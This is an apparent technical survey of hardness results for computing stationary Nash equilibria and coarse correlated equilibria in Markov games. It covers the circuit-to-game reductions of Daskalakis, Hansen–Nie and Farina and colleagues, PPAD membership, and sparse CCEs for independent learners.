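Turn-based games seem easier than general Markov games, which inherit the hardness of normal-form games. In a turn-based game with one state, only one player makes choices, so that player picks its best action. With a finite horizon, backward induction finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, because at each state and step the player who controls the state only has to pick its best action. Shapley observed in 1953 that both players in a discounted zero-sum turn-based game have optimal stationary policies that never randomise.

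### The two theorems

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium is still hard when the players' interests are not directly opposed and the policy must be stationary. Their first theorem is that, for some constant ε > 0, computing an ε-approximate perfect Nash equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard, even in two-player turn-based games with discount factor 1/2. It follows that computing an ε-approximate perfect stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard for two-player games with the same discount factor. The second theorem covers non-perfect equilibria. The table gives the accuracy at which each problem is hard, where S is the number of states and ε and c are positive constants. Each row applies both to Nash equilibria of turn-based games and to CCEs of general two-player games.

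| Stationary equilibrium | Hard at accuracy | Assumption needed for the proof of PPAD-hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | ε | None |
| Non-perfect | c/S | None |
| Non-perfect | ε | The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture |

In October 2026, Garrido-Merchán still listed the result in the last row as conditional on the conjecture.

By the simulation argument, these theorems also rule out efficient independent learners that always end up at a stationary equilibrium. They do not rule out learners whose policies depend on the step number, or learners whose average play over many episodes is an equilibrium.

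### What stationarity changes

A small game shows where the difficulty comes from. Ann controls state A and Bob controls state B. At A, Ann can stop, which gives her a reward of 2 and Bob 7 and ends the game, or pass, which gives no reward and moves the game to B. At B, Bob can stop, which gives him 2 and ends the game, or return, which gives Ann 7 and moves the game back to A. The discount factor γ is 1/2, and the values below are total discounted rewards, not multiplied by 1 − γ.

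Suppose first that neither player randomises. If Ann always stops, Bob should return, because half of 7 is more than 2. If Bob always returns, Ann should pass, because she then earns at least half of 7. But if Ann always passes, returning gains Bob nothing, so he should stop. And if Bob always stops, passing earns Ann nothing, so she should stop. No pair of these fixed choices is therefore an equilibrium, because one player always gains by switching.

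Backward induction has no trouble with this game. With one step left, both players stop. Each earlier choice is then a best reply to choices already made for the following steps:

| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at A | stop | stop | pass | pass | stop | stop |
| Bob at B | stop | return | return | stop | stop | return |

The pattern repeats every four steps and never settles, however far back the calculation goes. It is an equilibrium, but the players need to know the step number to follow it.

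In a stationary equilibrium, the players have to break the cycle by randomising. Let p be the probability that Ann stops at A and q the probability that Bob returns at B. Ann randomises only if stopping and passing are both worth 2 to her. Passing is worth ½ · q · (7 + ½ · 2) = 4q, so q = 1/2. Returning is worth ½ · [7p + (1 − p) · ½ · 2] = (1 + 6p)/2 to Bob, which equals 2 when p = 1/2. In the only stationary equilibrium, each player therefore chooses either action with probability 1/2 every time.

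In the stationary problem, the value of moving to B depends on Bob's policy, which must be a best reply to the policy Ann is still choosing. The policies and the values that justify them must therefore be found together, as a fixed point. With two states, this means solving two short equations. The hardness proof arranges the states of a large game so that the equations simulate almost any computation.

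In 2005, Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman used a two-state game of this kind to show that value iteration, which repeatedly updates state values from the previous estimates, can fail to find stationary equilibria in general-sum games.

### Why correlation does not help

In the game of Chicken, a traffic light helps because both drivers act at once and the light can prevent them from both going. In a turn-based game, only one player acts at each state, so a correlated stationary policy has no simultaneous actions to coordinate.

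Let π be any stationary joint policy. Let π′ be the product policy in which every player uses its own marginal from π at each state, meaning that it plays each action as often as π prescribes but independently of the others. The rewards and the next state depend only on the controller's action, which has the same distribution under π and π′. Since a stationary policy makes a fresh draw at every step, earlier draws matter only through the current state. States and rewards therefore follow the same distribution under both policies, and for every player i and starting state s,

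Vᵢ(π, s) = Vᵢ(π′, s).

Now suppose player i deviates to some policy σᵢ. At the states player i controls, σᵢ determines the action in both cases. At all other states, the controller's marginal is the same in both cases. So

Vᵢ(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ, s) = Vᵢ(σᵢ, π′₋ᵢ, s).

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that every deviation gains the same amount against π as against π′. Hence π is an ε-approximate CCE if and only if π′ is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, in both the perfect and the non-perfect versions. Computing the marginals takes little time, so a fast algorithm for stationary CCEs would give a fast algorithm for stationary Nash equilibria of turn-based games. It is therefore enough to prove that the Nash problem is hard.

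The argument does not cover mixtures of product policies, such as the average play of no-regret learners, because a mixture draws one product policy at the start of play, and that draw can correlate Ann's behaviour at A with Bob's at B.

### Circuits with loops

The reduction starts from the generalised-circuit problem. A generalised circuit consists of variables, each with a value between 0 and 1, and gates that restrict the value of one variable given the values of others. No two gates have the same output variable. Daskalakis and colleagues use three types of gate, with a tolerance ε:

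| Gate | Restriction on its output z |
|---|---|
| Constant | z equals 0, or z equals 1, as the gate specifies |
| Weighted sum of x and y | z is within ε of ξx + ζy, cut off at 0 and 1, for fixed weights ξ and ζ between −1 and 1 |
| Comparison of x and y | z is within ε of 1 if x ≤ y − ε, and within ε of 0 if x ≥ y + ε |

An ordinary circuit is easy to evaluate because values flow from inputs to outputs. In a generalised circuit, the gates may form loops, so the task is to find values that satisfy all the gates at once. For example, one gate may require y = 1 − x while another requires x = y. If we start from x = 0 and apply the gates in turn, x alternates between 0 and 1, but x = y = 1/2 satisfies both gates.

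The comparison gate can output any value when its two inputs are nearly equal. Without this allowance, some circuits would have no solution. For example, suppose a gate must output 1 if x is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and its output is x itself. No value of x meets this requirement, but x = 1/2 satisfies the comparison gate in the table.

With the tolerance, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the circuit has a solution. Conversely, gates can compute a complicated continuous function and a loop can feed its output back in as input, so solving the circuit means finding an approximate fixed point of that function. Aviad Rubinstein proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for some constant tolerance ε > 0.

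### Building a gate out of states

To turn a circuit into a game, Daskalakis and colleagues create one state for each variable. One player, here called the variable player, controls all of these states and chooses action 0 or 1 in each. The probability of action 1 represents the variable's value. A second player, the helper, controls one additional state for each gate. The game also has a sink, a state that it never leaves once it enters and where every player earns 0.

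One type of gate makes z the average of x and y. At the gate's helper state w, the helper can move the game to z with action 1, or to x or y with equal probability with action 0. The helper earns a reward worth 1/4 whenever the variable player chooses action 1 at x, y or z. It therefore prefers action 1 if z is larger than the average of x and y, and action 0 if z is smaller.

At z, the variable player moves to the sink with action 1 or to w with action 0. At w, the variable player gains 1/4 if the helper chooses z and loses 1/4 if the helper chooses x or y. So the two players push the value of z in opposite directions whenever that value is wrong.

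Suppose x = 0.2 and y = 0.8, so z should be 0.5. Let ε = 0.05 and, as in the proof, let the discount factor be ε² = 0.0025. The payoffs all lie one step ahead, so we can leave out their common discount when comparing them. Later rewards can change each payoff by at most 0.0025.

- If z = 0.7, moving to z is worth 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 to the helper, and moving to x or y is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The helper always moves to z. The variable player then gains about 0.25 by going from z to w, and nothing by going to the sink, so it always chooses action 0 at z. But this makes z equal to 0, not 0.7.
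- If z = 0.3, moving to z is worth only 0.075, so the helper always moves to x or y. The variable player would now lose about 0.25 by going to w, so it always chooses action 1 at z. This makes z equal to 1, not 0.3.

Neither value is possible in equilibrium. The same contradiction appears whenever z differs from 0.5 by more than 0.03. At a gap of 0.03, the helper gains 0.0075 from the better option, which equals the sum of the 0.005 by which later rewards can shift the comparison and the 0.0025 of error that the proof allows. In equilibrium, z must therefore be within the gate's tolerance.

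Other weights need different rewards and transition probabilities, and a negative weight needs a negative reward. In a comparison gate, the helper chooses between x and y, and the variable player wants to visit the helper state only if the helper will choose y. In a constant gate, the variable player receives a reward for the required action, and then the game moves to the sink.

The tiny discount factor keeps the gates from interfering with one another. The output of one gate is an input to others, so a player's choice at one state affects its rewards throughout the circuit, but at a discount factor of 0.0025, rewards beyond the next step count for almost nothing. To raise the discount factor to the theorem's 1/2, the new game continues as before with probability 0.005 at every step and otherwise moves to the sink. Since 1/2 × 0.005 = 0.0025, future rewards carry the same weight relative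 to present ones as in the old game.

The gate argument relies on players never choosing a clearly worse action. In an approximate equilibrium, they can do so occasionally, because a rare mistake lowers their average payoff only slightly. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore remove each player's clearly worse actions and rescale the remaining probabilities. This slightly changes the values of the other states, so the original equilibrium must be much more accurate than the gates to keep the total error small. With ε = 0.05, the proof requires an equilibrium accurate to ε⁸/144, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

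### Getting down to two players

If a different player controlled each state, one could join the gates directly. With only two players, the gates can require conflicting rewards for the helper. A variable may be the output of one gate and an input to several others, but the helper can have only one reward for action 1 at its state.

Suppose one gate sets z = x − y. The helper visits x with probability at most 1/2, so for x to count with full weight, the reward at x must be twice the reward at z. If another gate sets x = z − u, the reward at z must also be twice the reward at x. No nonzero rewards satisfy both conditions.

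Daskalakis and colleagues solve this by inserting a copying circuit between gates that conflict. The circuit compares the value to be copied with evenly spaced thresholds and averages the results. With ten thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a value of 0.63 exceeds six of them, so the copy is 0.6. The two inputs of a comparison gate must have equal rewards, but its output can have any reward, so the copy can have a different reward from the original. More closely spaced thresholds give a more accurate copy, and the number of thresholds depends only on ε, so the circuit grows by at most a constant factor. They call an assignment of rewards without conflicts a valid colouring. Without the copying circuits, they could still have shared the gates among five players.

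The game now has two players, and every sufficiently accurate perfect equilibrium gives a solution of the original circuit. This proves the first theorem.

### From every state to the average state

A non-perfect equilibrium only requires the players' gains from deviating to be small on average over the starting states. If the game is equally likely to start in any of its S states, an average gain of at most c/S means that the gains at all states add up to at most c. In a product policy, the best possible gain at a state is never negative, because a player can always keep its current policy. So no single state can have a gain above c, and the equilibrium is also a c-approximate perfect one. The published proof doesn't mention the uniform starting distribution, but it needs one, because a state where the game never starts would not count towards the average.

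If the average gain is only known to be below a constant, a small fraction of the states can have large gains. The gates at those states may fail, so the equilibrium is only guaranteed to yield values that satisfy most of the circuit's gates. It is not known whether finding such values is PPAD-hard. Under the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, it is PPAD-hard for some constant tolerance and some constant fraction of failed gates.

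Non-perfect equilibria matter for learning because agents cannot learn how to behave at states they never reach.

### The upper limit: membership in PPAD

A PPAD-hard problem could be harder than any problem in PPAD. In *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) set out to show that finding an approximate perfect Nash equilibrium in stationary policies is in PPAD, even when all players act at once. This membership result was the new part, since PPAD-hardness follows simply from the hardness of normal-form games.

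Writing the game in normal form would again take exponentially many actions, so Deng and colleagues adapt a function that Nash used in his existence proof, and apply it state by state. Let gᵢ(s, a) be the amount by which player i's value at s would rise if it always played a at that state, or 0 if the value would not rise. The function f changes the probability of a to

f(π)ᵢ(s, a) = [ πᵢ(a | s) + gᵢ(s, a) ] / [ 1 + Σ over b of gᵢ(s, b) ].

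In the game above, suppose Ann passes half the time and Bob returns three quarters of the time. If Ann always passed, her value at A would rise from about 2.55 to 3.23, so f raises her probability of passing from 0.50 to about 0.70. The policies that f leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria. Deng and colleagues also bound how quickly f can vary, so a path-following argument on a fine grid can locate an approximate fixed point.

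Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, reported that they could not verify one step of this proof, in the lemma that turns approximate fixed points into approximate equilibria. The step is delicate because changing a player's stationary policy at one state also changes how often the game returns there, so the player's value is not a linear function of the policy. They gave an independent proof that the problem is in PPAD when the error shrinks no faster than polynomially in the game's size and the discount factor is not too close to 1.

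Their proof uses a property they call pseudo-linearity. If a player gradually shifts from one action distribution to a better one at a single state, the player's value rises steadily, and shifting a fraction θ of the way gains between (1 − γ)θ and θ/(1 − γ) of the total improvement, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1/2, going halfway gains at least a quarter of the total improvement. This is close enough to linear for the standard fixed-point argument to work. Unlike this proof, Deng and colleagues' theorem also covers exponentially small errors.

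Every stationary Nash equilibrium is also a stationary CCE, so membership in PPAD carries over to CCEs. Together with the hardness theorem, this means that computing a perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-complete at a small enough constant accuracy and a discount factor of 1/2.

Jin and colleagues also proved, concurrently with and independently of Daskalakis and colleagues, that stationary Nash equilibria of turn-based games are PPAD-hard to compute. Their proof needs many players, each controlling one state, but it covers every fixed discount factor from 1/2 up to 1. It separates the gates with long chains of states where nothing happens, rather than by making the future nearly worthless, so rewards from distant gates arrive too late to matter. The problem remains hard even if each player has nonzero rewards at no more than four states. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if each player's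 only rewards are at a single state that it controls, and all have the same sign.

### A simpler proof with an explicit accuracy

The constant ε in the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues is unspecified and extremely small, so their result does not rule out fast algorithms at any accuracy of practical interest. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) proves PPAD-hardness for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The games in the proof have two players who strictly alternate turns, at most two actions per state, and a discount factor of 1/2. This result still does not rule out a fast algorithm that guarantees an error of 0.01.

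The improvement comes from reducing from a newer problem, Pure-Circuit, in which each variable is 0, 1 or undetermined. It needs only NOT gates, OR gates and "purify" gates, which copy an input of 0 or 1 to two outputs and make at least one output 0 or 1 when the input is undetermined. The problem remains PPAD-complete when the variables form two groups and every gate has its inputs in one group and its outputs in the other. Each player can therefore control one group, and the reduction needs no colouring.

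These gates tolerate more interference because they only have to distinguish low probabilities from high ones. Hansen and Nie treat a probability below about 0.049 as 0 and one above about 0.931 as 1. In a NOT gate with input u and output v, the player who controls v chooses between two actions. Action 0 leads to u, where that player earns 1 if the other player chooses action 1. Action 1 leads to a side state with a fixed reward, say 0.6, after which nobody earns anything. Rewards one step ahead are weighted by 1/4, so action 1 is worth 0.15.

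If u is at most 0.049, action 0 is worth at most 0.049/4 plus 1/12 for all later rewards, or about 0.096, so the controller must almost always choose action 1. If u is at least 0.931, action 0 is worth at least 0.233, so the controller must almost always choose action 0. In both cases v is the opposite of u, and the margins are wide enough that the discount factor can be 1/2 from the start.

Hansen and Nie also studied exact equilibria. For two-player turn-based games, the exact problem is in PPAD too. If all the numbers in such a game are rational, it has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities. This guarantee fails with three players, since some games have only one stationary equilibrium and its probabilities are irrational. With four players, computing an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number.

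### Is a stationary policy worth wanting?

In the published version of their paper, Daskalakis and colleagues recommend giving up on stationarity and aiming for nonstationary Markov CCEs, which are tractable to compute and learn. Deng and colleagues had objected to time-dependent solutions because they may rest on threats that a player would not want to carry out. This objection has limited force against backward induction, because its policies are perfect up to the chosen horizon and steps beyond the horizon have almost no weight at the start of the game. However, the policy is longer, with one table for each step instead of a single table, and players must keep track of the time.

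The hardness theorems also leave open whether stationary CCEs remain hard to find in games where several players influence the rewards at the same state and a shared signal could help them. The turn-based proofs don't settle this because, as Farina and colleagues observed, they depend on every stationary CCE being in effect a Nash equilibrium.

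## Stationary equilibria when one player controls every transition

In July 2026, Farina and colleagues answered this question for single-controller games, in which one player alone controls every transition, although every player's action may affect the rewards. For example, a driver decides where a car goes next, but how much the driver and passenger enjoy each stop can depend on what both do there. Since both act at the same state, a shared signal can help them.

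There were reasons to expect an efficient algorithm for finding a CCE. Every normal-form game belongs to this class, because it has only one state and so no transitions to control. A CCE of such a game is easy to find, even though a Nash equilibrium is hard to find. Finding a CCE is also easy if the controller's actions affect only the transitions and the other players' actions affect only the rewards. The others can then compute a CCE at each state separately, and the controller faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

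Farina and colleagues proved that finding a stationary CCE is nevertheless PPAD-hard, even with two players and two actions per state. The result holds for any constant discount factor in [1/16, 1).

| Stationary CCE | Hard at accuracy | Assumption needed for the proof of PPAD-hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Any ε below 1/65,536 | None |
| Non-perfect | κ/S², with κ about 10⁻⁷ | None |
| Non-perfect | A small constant | The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture |

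Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that OpenAI has announced a proof of a stronger form of that conjecture, but they still state their result that depends on the conjecture as conditional. The membership result for stationary Nash equilibria also places the perfect version in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete.

These hardness results require smaller errors than those for turn-based games. The constant 1/65,536 is about 40 times smaller than Hansen and Nie's, so a fast algorithm with an error of 0.001 remains possible. For non-perfect equilibria, the unconditional result requires an error that shrinks like 1/S², while Daskalakis and colleagues needed only 1/S.

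### Pure-Circuit

The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, which Hansen and Nie also used. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) designed this problem in *Pure-Circuit* to replace generalised circuits, for which Rubinstein had proved hardness only for a tiny, unspecified tolerance. In Pure-Circuit, any node value other than exactly 0 or 1 counts as undetermined, written ⊥.

| Gate | Rule |
|---|---|
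| NOT, from u to v | If u is 0, v is 1. If u is 1, v is 0. |
| OR, from u₀ and u₁ to w | If both inputs are 0, w is 0. If either input is 1, w is 1, even if the other is ⊥. |
| PURIFY, from u to v₀ and v₁ | If u is 0 or 1, both outputs equal u. If u is ⊥, at least one output is 0 or 1. |

In all other cases, the outputs can take any value. The circuit may contain loops, but no node is the output of two gates. The task is to choose a value for every node so that all the rules hold.

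If nodes could take only the values 0 and 1, a loop of three NOT gates would have no solution. With ⊥ but without PURIFY, setting every node to ⊥ would trivially solve every circuit. To see what PURIFY changes, take a PURIFY gate from u to v₀ and v₁, and a NOT gate from v₀ back to u. If u were 0, v₀ would also be 0, and the NOT gate would require u to be 1. By the same argument, u cannot be 1, so it must be ⊥. At least one output of the PURIFY gate must then be 0 or 1. It cannot be v₀, because the NOT gate would then force u to be 0 or 1. The solutions are therefore u = v₀ = ⊥, with v₁ either 0 or 1.

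Deligkas and colleagues proved that Pure-Circuit is PPAD-complete by a reduction from a computational version of Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial counterpart of Brouwer's theorem. Their circuit tests whether a candidate point is a solution and feeds the result back, which forces the point to change if it isn't one. Some of the candidate's bits may be ⊥, so a tree of PURIFY gates makes many copies of the point, most of which contain only 0s and 1s. The feedback works only because an OR gate must output 1 whenever either input is 1, even if the other is ⊥. Without that requirement, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

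### From a circuit to a game

Farina and colleagues create one state for each node of the circuit. In each state, the controller and a second player, here called the matcher, simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The matcher earns 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. The controller's reward equals the matcher's action, so the controller cares about its own action only because that action determines the next state.

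Let qᵤ be the probability that the controller plays 1 at the state of node u, and let pᵤ be the probability that the matcher does. The matcher's probability encodes the value of the node:

- u is 0 if pᵤ is at most 1/4
- u is 1 if pᵤ is at least 3/4
- u is ⊥ if pᵤ is in between

The game also has sinks. Each one pays the controller a fixed reward at every step and pays the matcher nothing.

With a discount factor of 1/16, the current step carries 15/16 of the total weight, so the state of node u is worth between (15/16)·pᵤ and (15/16)·pᵤ + 1/16 to the controller. A higher pᵤ gives the controller more reason to move to that state. Each gate uses this incentive by making the controller choose, at the output's state, between moving to the input's state and moving to a sink of known value.

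| Output of | Controller's action 0 leads to | Controller's action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | The input's state | A sink worth 1/2 |
| OR | A sink worth 21/64 | One of the two inputs' states, with equal probability |
| PURIFY, first output | A sink worth 89/128 | The input's state |
| PURIFY, second output | A sink worth 39/128 | The input's state |

In the turn-based reduction of Daskalakis and colleagues, different gates could require conflicting rewards at the same state. Here every node's state has the same rewards, and only the destinations differ. Each node is the output of at most one gate, so its state never needs two sets of destinations.

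Discount factors above 1/16 can be covered by making the game stay in its current state with a suitably chosen fixed probability at every step, whatever the players do. Every stationary policy then has exactly the same value as in the original game. For a discount factor of 0.99, the game moves on about once every 1,485 steps.

### The two gadgets

A correlated policy can pair the players' actions in any way, so pᵤ and qᵤ do not determine how often the actions match. This pairing can deter deviations. For example, if both players follow the same fair coin, their actions always match, but a matcher who ignores the coin matches only half the time. The proof needs two conditions that hold however the actions are paired.

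The controller-forcing gadget pushes the controller towards a pure choice. If one action's destination is worth at least 1/256 more to the controller than the other's, the controller must choose that action with probability at least 15/16. The difference arrives one step later, so it is worth at least 1/16 × 1/256 = 1/4,096 now. If the controller chose the worse action with probability above 1/16, it could gain more than 1/65,536 by always choosing the better one. The equilibrium accuracy required by the theorem rules out a gain that large. The controller also loses nothing by ignoring the shared signal, because its immediate reward depends only on the matcher's action.

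The copy gadget then transfers the controller's choice to the matcher. If qᵤ is at least 15/16, pᵤ must be above 3/4, and if qᵤ is at most 1/16, pᵤ must be below 1/4. Suppose instead that qᵤ is at least 15/16 but pᵤ is at most 3/4. The two probabilities differ by at least 3/16, so the actions match at most 13/16 of the time, however they are correlated. If the matcher always played 1, the actions would match at least 15/16 of the time. This gains at least 1/8 in the current step, which has weight 15/16, and loses at most 1/16 later. The net gain is at least 7/128, far more than the equilibrium allows. Correlation cannot prevent this because the controller nearly always plays the same action.

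### Following a gate from input to output

Suppose a NOT gate runs from u to v and pᵤ = 0.2, so u is 0. The state of u is worth between 0.19 and 0.25 to the controller. At the state of v, action 0 leads to the state of u, and action 1 leads to a sink worth 0.5. These two values differ by much more than 1/256, so the controller must play 1 with probability at least 15/16. The copy gadget then makes pᵥ larger than 3/4, so v is 1, as the gate requires.

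If pᵤ = 0.9, the state of u is worth at least 0.84, so the controller plays 0 to go there, the matcher copies that action, and v is 0. If pᵤ = 0.5, the state of u is worth between 0.47 and 0.53, so the sink may be better, worse or equally good. The output can then be anything, which the NOT rule permits when the input is ⊥.

For an OR gate, an input of 0 is worth at most 19/64, so if both inputs are 0, the controller prefers the sink worth 21/64 and plays 0. An input of 1 is worth at least 45/64. Even if the other input's state is worth nothing, the average is at least 45/128, which is more than the sink's 42/128, so the controller plays 1.

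A PURIFY gate compares its input with two thresholds, at about 0.70 and 0.30. When pᵤ = 0.5, the input's value lies between them, so the first output is 0 and the second is 1. An input near one threshold may leave that threshold's output undetermined, but it is far enough from the other threshold to determine the other output.

### Equilibria that hold only on average

A non-perfect equilibrium limits only a player's average gain from deviating over the starting states, so correlation can hide failures of the copy gadget. If the matcher deviates by always playing the controller's more likely action, it gains at states where copying has failed but loses at states where both players were following the same coin, and the losses can cancel the gains.

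Farina and colleagues therefore add a small bonus λ, less than 1/180, to the controller's reward when the actions differ, and scale its other reward by 1 − λ. If the matcher's deviation fails because the actions are well paired, the controller can earn more of the bonus by randomising on its own with the same probabilities. Neither deviation changes how often the game visits each state. If G_M is the matcher's gain from its deviation and G_C is the controller's gain from randomising on its own, then

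G_M + G_C/λ = Σ over u of d(u) · [ max(qᵤ, 1 − qᵤ) − qᵤpᵤ − (1 − qᵤ)(1 − pᵤ) ],

where d(u) is the discounted share of time spent at the state of u. The actual probability of a match has cancelled out. The bracket is the matcher's best chance of matching with a fixed action, minus its chance if both players randomised independently. It is never negative, and it is at least 7/32 wherever copying has failed. If copying fails often, at least one player therefore has a profitable deviation.

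At accuracy κ/S², this argument and a similar one for the controller-forcing gadget rule out any failure, so the equilibrium solves the whole circuit. At constant accuracy, a small fraction of the gates may fail, so the proof relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that the conjecture can equally be stated for Pure-Circuit.

### A solution that is not close to a Nash equilibrium

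Farina and colleagues give an example with three gates. A NOT gate takes a as input and outputs d, an OR gate combines d with b to give e, and a PURIFY gate copies e to two outputs. At the state of a, a shared random signal has both players play 0 with probability 4/5 and both play 1 with probability 1/5. At the state of b, each player tosses its own fair coin to choose between 0 and 1. At the other four states, both always play 1. The matcher's probabilities give a = 0, b = ⊥ and 1 everywhere else, which satisfies all three gates.

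This policy is an exact perfect CCE of the game without the bonus. At the state of a, the actions always match. If the players kept the same probabilities but randomised independently, their actions would match only 0.68 of the time. A matcher could then raise this to 0.8 by always playing 0, which would increase its value by 15/16 × 0.12 = 9/80, or about 0.11. The product policy is therefore far from a Nash equilibrium.

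The circuit in the example has no loops and is easy to solve by hand, so the example is not evidence of hardness. It does show that this proof differs from the turn-based ones, which made correlation useless and then relied on the hardness of computing Nash equilibria. The new proof has to extract a circuit solution from every sufficiently accurate stationary CCE, including strongly correlated ones.

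The older approach could not have worked here. Ioannis Anagnostides and three co-authors showed in 2024 that a gradient-based method finds stationary Nash equilibria in single-controller games if the players' separate probabilities in every CCE form a Nash equilibrium. Unless PPAD-hard problems are easy, the hard games in this class must therefore have a correlated CCE in which those probabilities do not form a Nash equilibrium.

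### Why the minimax route fails

In 1989, Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler proved, without using a fixed-point theorem, that correlated equilibria exist in normal-form games. They applied the minimax theorem to a zero-sum game in which one side chooses a joint distribution and the other chooses a deviation. Because the minimax theorem is closely tied to linear programming, their approach also suggests an efficient algorithm.

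In a similar approach to single-controller games, one side chooses the stationary joint policy and the other chooses a deviation for the controller. The result resembles a zero-sum Markov game. Shapley solved such games by repeatedly updating the value of every state. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a unique solution.

Shapley's method treats each state separately once the values of the next states are known, but the conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) link the states. Let y(s, a, b) be the discounted share of time in which the game is at state s, the controller plays a and the matcher plays b. The matcher's equilibrium conditions are linear in y because the matcher cannot change how often the game visits s. The controller can deviate so as to visit s more often, and its reward there then depends on how likely the matcher is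 to play b on each visit. That probability is the share of time in which the matcher plays b at s divided by the total share of time at s, which makes the controller's conditions nonlinear in y.

Farina and colleagues report that relaxing the linked conditions adds solutions that are not CCEs of the original game. The conditions that would let gradient methods converge quickly to a solution also do not hold.

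The hardness theorem makes it unlikely that a cleverer version of the plan would work. A well-behaved contraction like Shapley's would place the problem in PLS, the class of search problems whose solutions exist because a sequence of improving steps must end. Since the problem is PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD would then also be in PLS, which would be surprising.

### A shared seed makes the problem easy

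In the same games, no-regret learning efficiently produces a CCE if the players may share a random seed, drawn once before play. The method describes the controller's policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr[ sₜ = s and the controller plays a at step t ], with t starting at 0.

Only the controller's policy affects d. The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of one linear equation for each state s′,

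Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · μ(s′) + γ · Σ over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) · d(s, a),

which states that the time spent at s′ comes from starting there or arriving from elsewhere. With 50 states and two actions, the controller has about 10¹⁵ deterministic stationary policies, but d consists of only 100 numbers.

When the other players' behaviour is fixed, the controller's value is linear in d, so the controller can keep its regret low with standard methods for linear problems. When d is fixed, each other player's value is linear in its own action probabilities, so that player can run a rule such as Hedge at each state. No opponent can change the transitions the controller faces, so the difficulty in the mazes of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues does not arise.

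The uniform mixture of the policies from all episodes is an approximate CCE, by the equivalence between regret and CCE. This mixture is not necessarily a stationary Markov policy, because the seed selects which of the policies the players follow.

The driver and passenger example shows why the seed is hard to remove. The driver gets a reward of 0.6 for going home, or for going to a café, 1 if the passenger pays and 0 otherwise. The passenger's reward is always 0. Before they leave, a shared fair coin decides the plan. After heads, the driver goes to the café and the passenger pays. After tails, the driver goes home, and the passenger would not have paid at the café. The driver earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for always going to the café and 0.6 for always going home, so the plan is a CCE.

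Under a stationary Markov policy, play at the café cannot depend on the earlier coin flip. If the policy copies what happens on actual visits, the passenger always pays, and the policy is not a CCE because the driver would earn 1 by always going to the café. If the passenger instead pays half the time, as the coin prescribes overall, the policy is still not a CCE, because the driver earns only 0.55 by following it and would earn 0.6 by always going home.

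Other stationary CCEs of this small game are easy to find, such as always going to the café with a passenger who always pays. In large games, the hardness theorem rules out any polynomial-time method that always turns the output of no-regret learning into a stationary Markov CCE.

The seeded mixture also gives a weaker guarantee than a stationary Markov CCE, because the learners' regret covers only deviations to stationary policies. A player with memory might work out the seed during play and exploit it, as in the ten rounds of matching pennies. Farina and colleagues leave open whether learners using stationary policies can efficiently achieve no regret, even against stationary deviations alone, in discounted games where several players control the transitions.

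## Why short mixtures of independent Markov policies are hard to find

In finite-horizon games, where policies may depend on the step number, backward induction finds a CCE in polynomial time, but independent learners cannot play it without shared random bits. They produce a list of product policies, one for each episode. Foster and colleagues prove in their first theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a suitable list of Markov policies, even in two-player games, unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

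### The sparse CCE problem

A CCE is T-sparse if it is an even mixture of T product policies. In the problem that Foster and colleagues call SparseMarkovCCE, the task is to find a list σ⁽¹⁾, …, σ⁽ᵀ⁾ for a given Markov game such that

- every σ⁽ᵗ⁾ is a product Markov policy
- the even mixture of the list is an ε-approximate CCE, which means that no player's regret exceeds εT.

The policies on the list may use only the current state and the step number, while a deviating player may use everything it has seen during the episode. The proof depends on this difference. If deviations also had to be Markov, polynomial-time algorithms would exist, as Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria*.

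Independent learners that play Markov policies and keep their regret low produce such a list as a by-product. A centralised algorithm can instead choose all the policies together, revise the first after computing the last, and avoid simulating any learning. The theorem rules out fast centralised algorithms too, because it applies however the list is computed.

A solution always exists, because T copies of a Nash equilibrium in Markov policies form a valid list with no error. When T is 1, the only solutions are approximate Nash equilibria, so the problem is as hard as finding one. A larger T allows many more solutions, so it is not obvious that the problem stays hard.

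In normal-form games, short mixtures of independent strategies are easy to find. If each player has m actions and both run Hedge, they need on the order of (log m)/ε² rounds to reach an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). For 5,000 actions and ε = 0.05, that is about 3,400 rounds, ignoring constant factors. The 3,400 pairs of mixed strategies they play form a sparse CCE, although none of the pairs has to be close to a Nash equilibrium.

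Short lists are also practical because they take less storage. Anagnostides and colleagues note that when each strategy is a large neural network, storing a CCE means storing every network on the list.

### The theorem

Let n be the size of the Markov game, which is never less than its number of states. Suppose that

T < exp(ε²√n / 32),

and that some algorithm solves SparseMarkovCCE in time U for every two-player Markov game of size at most n. The theorem states that one can then find a 4ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of any two-player normal-form game with about √n/2 actions per player. The time needed is at most (nTU) raised to a fixed power.

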